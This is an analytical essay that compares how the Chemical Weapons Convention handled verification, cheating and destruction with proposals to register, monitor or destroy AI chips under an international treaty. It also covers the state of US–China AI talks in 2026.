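No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues nonetheless include the power to conduct them among the measures that have been crucial to arms control. An unused power can only have worked by deterrence, and the Syrian case suggests that it deterred Assad very little.

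Governments rarely explain in public why they have not requested an inspection, but there are several likely reasons. A request needs evidence, and presenting it may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accuser has helped a guilty state look innocent. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories. And the longer nobody uses the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look.

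States have usually had milder or better-suited options too. Britain could invite the OPCW to Salisbury because the attack happened in Britain. Inspectors in Syria worked under special decisions by the Executive Council and the UN Security Council. After the Navalny poisoning, Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia under the treaty's clarification procedure in October 2021, and Russia replied with questions of its own. At that year's conference, 55 members issued a joint statement on the poisoning (recorded in *OPCW*, The Trench's page on the meeting), but none of them asked for an inspection in Russia.

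### Weapons outside the 2023 milestone

Four countries remain outside the treaty. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. They do not have to declare anything, so the verified total excludes any weapons they hold. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North Korean stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. If that is roughly right, North Korea has about as much as the six smallest declared arsenals combined, or more.

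The milestone also left out old and abandoned weapons, which the treaty handles under separate rules. Farmers and builders in Belgium and France still dig up gas shells from the First World War. Japan estimates that its forces left several hundred thousand chemical munitions in China in 1945, and it is paying to recover and destroy them. States also did not have to declare weapons they had dumped at sea before 1985, or buried on their own territory before 1977 and left there. Most of these munitions are a danger to whoever finds them rather than a military reserve.

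### How much does the cheating count against the treaty?

For a critic of the CWC, Syria is the decisive case. A member used nerve agent after joining, hid munitions through a decade of inspections and kept them until rebels overthrew it. A defender can answer that the known violations are small beside the arsenals that states destroyed, and that investigators caught them and named those responsible. The record of who established what supports that answer only in part:

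| Incident | What the OPCW confirmed | Who named a perpetrator |
|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | The OPCW: Syrian air force |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Sarin | Joint UN–OPCW panel: Syrian government |
| Douma, 2018 | Chlorine | The OPCW: Syrian air force |
| Salisbury, 2018 | The Novichok that Britain had identified | Britain: Russian military intelligence |
| Navalny, 2020 | A Novichok-type agent | Western governments: Russian state |
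| Ukraine, 2024–25 | CS tear gas | United States, Germany, Netherlands: Russian forces |

Every case in the table involves the use of chemical weapons. An attack leaves casualties, craters and contaminated soil, while a hidden stock leaves very little evidence until someone finds it. The OPCW has become good at detecting use but has had much less success detecting hidden stocks. The defender's claim about scale has the same weakness, since it is based only on known violations. If Russia had kept back 5 per cent of its arsenal, the hidden stock would have been about 2,000 tonnes, more than Syria ever declared. There is no public evidence that Russia did this, but the destruction record can't rule it out.

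Destroying declared weapons still achieved a great deal, even in Syria. Without it, Assad would have had another 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for the rest of the war. The chemicals he hid let him carry out atrocities, but they were not enough to replace what he had lost.

The penalties were real but limited. Confirmed chemical attacks in Syria became rare after the air strikes of April 2018, though by then Assad was winning the war and needed gas less. Losing its vote did not persuade his government to declare more. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have since imposed sanctions on Russian officials, laboratories and military units over chemical weapons. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, before the American finding on Ukraine, but kept its vote in the full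 conference. The CWC lets members refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, but Russia can veto any action against itself there and repeatedly shielded Syria. If the Dutch and German intelligence services are right, Russian use of chemicals in Ukraine increased while the sanctions were in force.

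## How could AI chips and data centres be destroyed or converted under inspection?

Two main proposals would control AI chips roughly as the CWC controlled chemical weapons. One would keep nearly all the chips, register them and monitor their use. The other would destroy a share of them.

### A register of chips

The more detailed plan is a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require approval for smaller runs of more than 10²² operations.

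Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or connected by fast links, so an owner could not escape the rule by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

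Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Under the CWC, states had only 30 days to submit declarations, but they were mostly declaring weapons that their own armed forces held.

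Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They expect inspectors to have little trouble finding sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably little trouble finding sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. But at the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 would pass it in about four months. Inspectors could therefore miss clusters big enough to break the treaty's central rule. To find them, the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections, which CWC members have never used.

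The draft does require some destruction. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until officials certify their destruction, and owners may not destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts without permission. This rule is sensible because an owner could easily hide a chip by falsely reporting that it had been destroyed. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and then spent years unable to prove it.

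Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If a factory closed or switched to other products, inspectors would oversee the change and then stop monitoring it. The CWC was stricter, giving inspectors access to converted chemical plants for at least ten years. It is odd that the draft would end monitoring so early, because according to the companion website If Anyone Builds It, chips last only a few years while a factory can keep making them for many.

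The CWC factories that Scher and colleagues cite are a precedent for declaration and inspection, not for destroying chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the chip factories, and estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity for a breakout. They decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and because the chips are valuable for permitted work. Destruction remains a possible penalty. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a state kept breaking the treaty.

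### Destroying a share of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler arrangement in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He accepts that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because it would leave chips available for safety research and ordinary business. But he thinks destruction is much easier to verify than use, since inspectors would not have to work out what anyone was computing.

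The inspectors' work would resemble that at Blue Grass. They would check serial numbers against a list, test a sample to make sure the state was not handing over broken chips, and watch the chips go through a shredder. They would also have to count computing capacity instead of units, or each side would give up its oldest hardware first. If both countries destroyed the same fraction of their capacity, the ratio between them would stay the same, which would suit whichever was ahead.

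The difficulty is that a fraction means little unless both sides know the total. Suppose a state hides a fraction *h* of its chips and destroys a fraction *d* of the rest. It was supposed to end up with 1 − *d* of its original stock. It actually has the hidden chips, *h*, plus the surviving declared chips, (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*). Dividing what it has by what it should have gives:

1 + *hd*/(1 − *d*)

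The table shows the result for a state that starts with 100 chips and hides five of them.

| Share of declared chips destroyed | Chips meant to remain | Chips that do remain | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 5% |
| 75% | 25 | 28.75 | 15% |
| 90% | 10 | 14.5 | 45% |
| 99% | 1 | 5.95 | 495% |

One reply to Greenblatt puts the excess at 50 per cent when the state destroys 90 per cent. That figure is based on the state keeping 10 per cent of its original stock as well as the hidden 5 per cent, which would leave it with 15 chips for every 100 it started with, instead of 14.5. The difference is small, and the reply is right that deeper cuts need a more accurate count. If each side could tolerate an excess of 10 per cent, it could miss a tenth of the other's chips when both destroyed half, but only about one chip in 90 when both destroyed nine-tenths.

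People disagree about whether anyone can count that well. In the discussion of Greenblatt's proposal, the optimistic view is that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5 per cent, partly because companies have had little reason so far to falsify their records. The reply is that two published estimates of how many chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50 per cent. The error in a national total should be smaller, because those estimates cover only one company's output in one year. But China and the United States might also refuse to trust sales records from each other's chip makers.

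With only a mediocre count of the chips, halving the stock therefore looks feasible, but destroying nearly all of it does not. CWC members could accept total destruction because a little hidden gas was worth little, but a few per cent of a large country's chips, if hidden, could be worth far more.

The START agreements may be a closer model. Under them, the United States and Russia cut their nuclear forces but kept large ones. Another participant in the discussion objected that surplus warheads contribute almost nothing to an economy, while even very old AI chips can do useful civilian work.

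### What would conversion mean for a data centre?

A state that converted a chemical weapons factory had to destroy the factory's special equipment. A data centre has no equivalent parts that inspectors could remove to make it harmless. The chips that run a finished model for customers can also train a new one, and the owner can switch between these uses by loading different software.

The nearest thing to special equipment is the network between the chips. Scher (2025) explains why in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty. In a common form of large-scale training, each group of chips, perhaps 64 of them, processes its own share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange their corrections to the model, which requires moving a lot of data. Groups that are only running a finished model barely need to communicate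 with each other. If inspectors put slow links between the groups, the site could keep serving customers, but a large training run would become very inefficient.

By the CWC's standard, this is a weak form of conversion. The owner could reinstall fast cables and restore the training centre for a small fraction of the cost of a new one, so inspectors would have to stay. Nobody has settled how large the groups should be or how slow the links should be. Better methods of training over slow connections would also defeat the restriction, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on such methods.

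Another option is to switch the chips off. The draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, and inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. Under the CWC, closing a factory was only a step towards destroying or converting it. Chips that had been switched off could be running again almost as soon as the inspectors left.

If the chips stay on, inspectors have to monitor their use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a developer of verification tools, gives examples of what an operator might have to prove:

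- The chips are running models and not training them.
- The model in use is a particular one that has passed agreed safety tests.
- A permitted training run is using the agreed code and data.

Inspectors can check such claims in several ways. Meters can record power use, heat and network traffic, which differ between kinds of work. Operators can declare each job and let inspectors rerun a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match. Chips could also report on their own activity, which would give the most detail, but the state under inspection physically holds the chips and may have skilled people trying to falsify those reports.

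Even a perfect test for training would not be enough. *Proving the Negative* points out that developers can add new capabilities to a finished model by letting it reason for longer, and Daley concludes that training compute is not "a permanent proxy". In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would get harder, and might become impossible, the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement. Models have improved a good deal since then, which weakens Scher and colleagues' case for policing training and leaving other uses mostly alone.

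### How ready are the tools in 2026?

In August 2025 Scher called the verification of chip use "early stage research" and said researchers were not sure which approach to take. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that secure on-chip reporting will take another two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready in months. Adding it to existing chips would then take another year or two, if officials were already tracking those chips.

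There has been some progress since, and Amodo says the field is now developing the basic components and running pilots. Amodo makes these tools and has no obvious reason to understate their progress, but it doesn't claim to have a system ready for a treaty. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes the existing methods as a patchwork. Some chips and servers can already produce cryptographic evidence of how their owners have configured them and what they are running. Aarne proposes combining this evidence with tamper-evident cameras and logs of who enters the building, so that outsiders could check the whole site. *Time* magazine's Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls verification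 "an orphaned problem", which influential people have noticed without agreeing on what to do next.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more hopeful. It argues that inspectors could start with simple methods, working on site beside the staff, questioning them, examining the hardware and reading the digital records. An operator would struggle to hide a large unapproved training run from inspectors with that much access. This is persuasive for declared sites, and OPCW inspectors worked in roughly this way at destruction plants, but these methods would not find undeclared sites.

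Inspection also requires the host to accept foreigners inside its most valuable laboratories. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. He wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, but regards it as conjecture whether anyone can build them to withstand a hostile government.

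Destruction has a clear advantage here, because an inspector who watches chips being shredded learns almost nothing about what they were used for. But the inspector still has to count the chips that remain, and searching for hidden ones raises the same fear of spying.

### Civilian goods with private owners

How much access inspectors need depends partly on two factors that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe set out in *Dual Use Deception*: how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy. Daley uses their work to compare missiles in silos, which are easy to recognise and are separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places large AI clusters "uneasily between the cases". They are as conspicuous as missile silos, but one cluster may serve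 shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

Chemical weapons and their factories were easier to destroy or convert under inspection than AI chips and data centres would be. AI chips have more in common with the civilian chemical industry, which is inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention but does not have to be destroyed.

NIPP, an American defence policy institute, takes the objection further. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapon, and so is poorly suited to arms control by counting and capping. This argument is weaker against limits on chips, which are physical objects that people can count, than against limits on AI in general. But governments would probably still resist a cap on chips, since it would also limit much of their civilian economy.

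Scher makes several of these points himself. Governments owned the weapons in earlier treaties, while private companies do most AI development. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and not everyone yet regards it as dangerous. He compares the market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out, at about $10 billion, with the value of Nvidia's shares, at about $4 trillion. Sales and share values measure different things, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still very large. A government that ordered companies to destroy their chips would probably have to compensate them, and no CWC member faced a comparable bill for its weapons.

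In other respects, chips are easier to destroy than chemical weapons. Shredding a chip poses none of the dangers of taking apart old chemical munitions, so the parties could finish the work within weeks or months of agreeing on a count.

Destroyed chips are also harder to replace than destroyed sarin, which a competent chemical industry can make again. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and Scher guesses that about three factories produce nearly all of these processors. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China's own supply chain is growing, so this advantage may not last.

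The effect of destroying chips also disappears if factories keep selling new ones. If a country bought as many chips each year as it had before the destruction, it could replace half its stock in six months and 90 per cent in about eleven. This is why the draft lets its governing council cap annual chip production.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most robust approach would be to stop building AI chips and to stop building and maintaining the factories that make them, according to openparliament.ca. If Anyone Builds It treats a ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring fails. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories, because some of the processes that make AI chips also make phone chips.

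Hidden chips wear out within years, whereas some of the mustard agent at Blue Grass was still dangerous after decades. But unless a ban on research also held, a hidden cluster could become more dangerous as it aged, because better training methods would let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 1,000 hidden chips could do in three years' time what takes 27,000 today.

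Scher uses the historical cases to show that a treaty on AI is not "totally crazy", but he cautions that they do not show one would be easy. The draft treaty likewise says that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China began 2026 with little cooperation on AI beyond a 2024 understanding that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May their presidents agreed to start official talks on AI (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). In a July letter, AI labs asked Washington for an internationally coordinated slowdown that governments would back and verify (Fortune, 2026).

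When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he called for AI safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's announcement uses the term "AI". The name therefore does not indicate that the talks concern a ban on superintelligence of the kind Scher and colleagues want. The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged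 that the summit had produced "no major breakthroughs", although analysts valued the working groups it created.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

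The United States and China were still rivals over chips. Scott (2026) reported in *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the dispute threatened to overshadow it. Export limits also give Chinese buyers a reason to conceal how many chips they have, which would make it harder to get the count that Greenblatt's proposal needs.

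The text that the two governments published in September on the dialogue and the incident channel does not mention destroying, disabling or counting chips. The guardrails that officials described in November do not appear to include any of these steps either. So far the idea of destroying chips under inspection seems to have come from researchers and campaigners.
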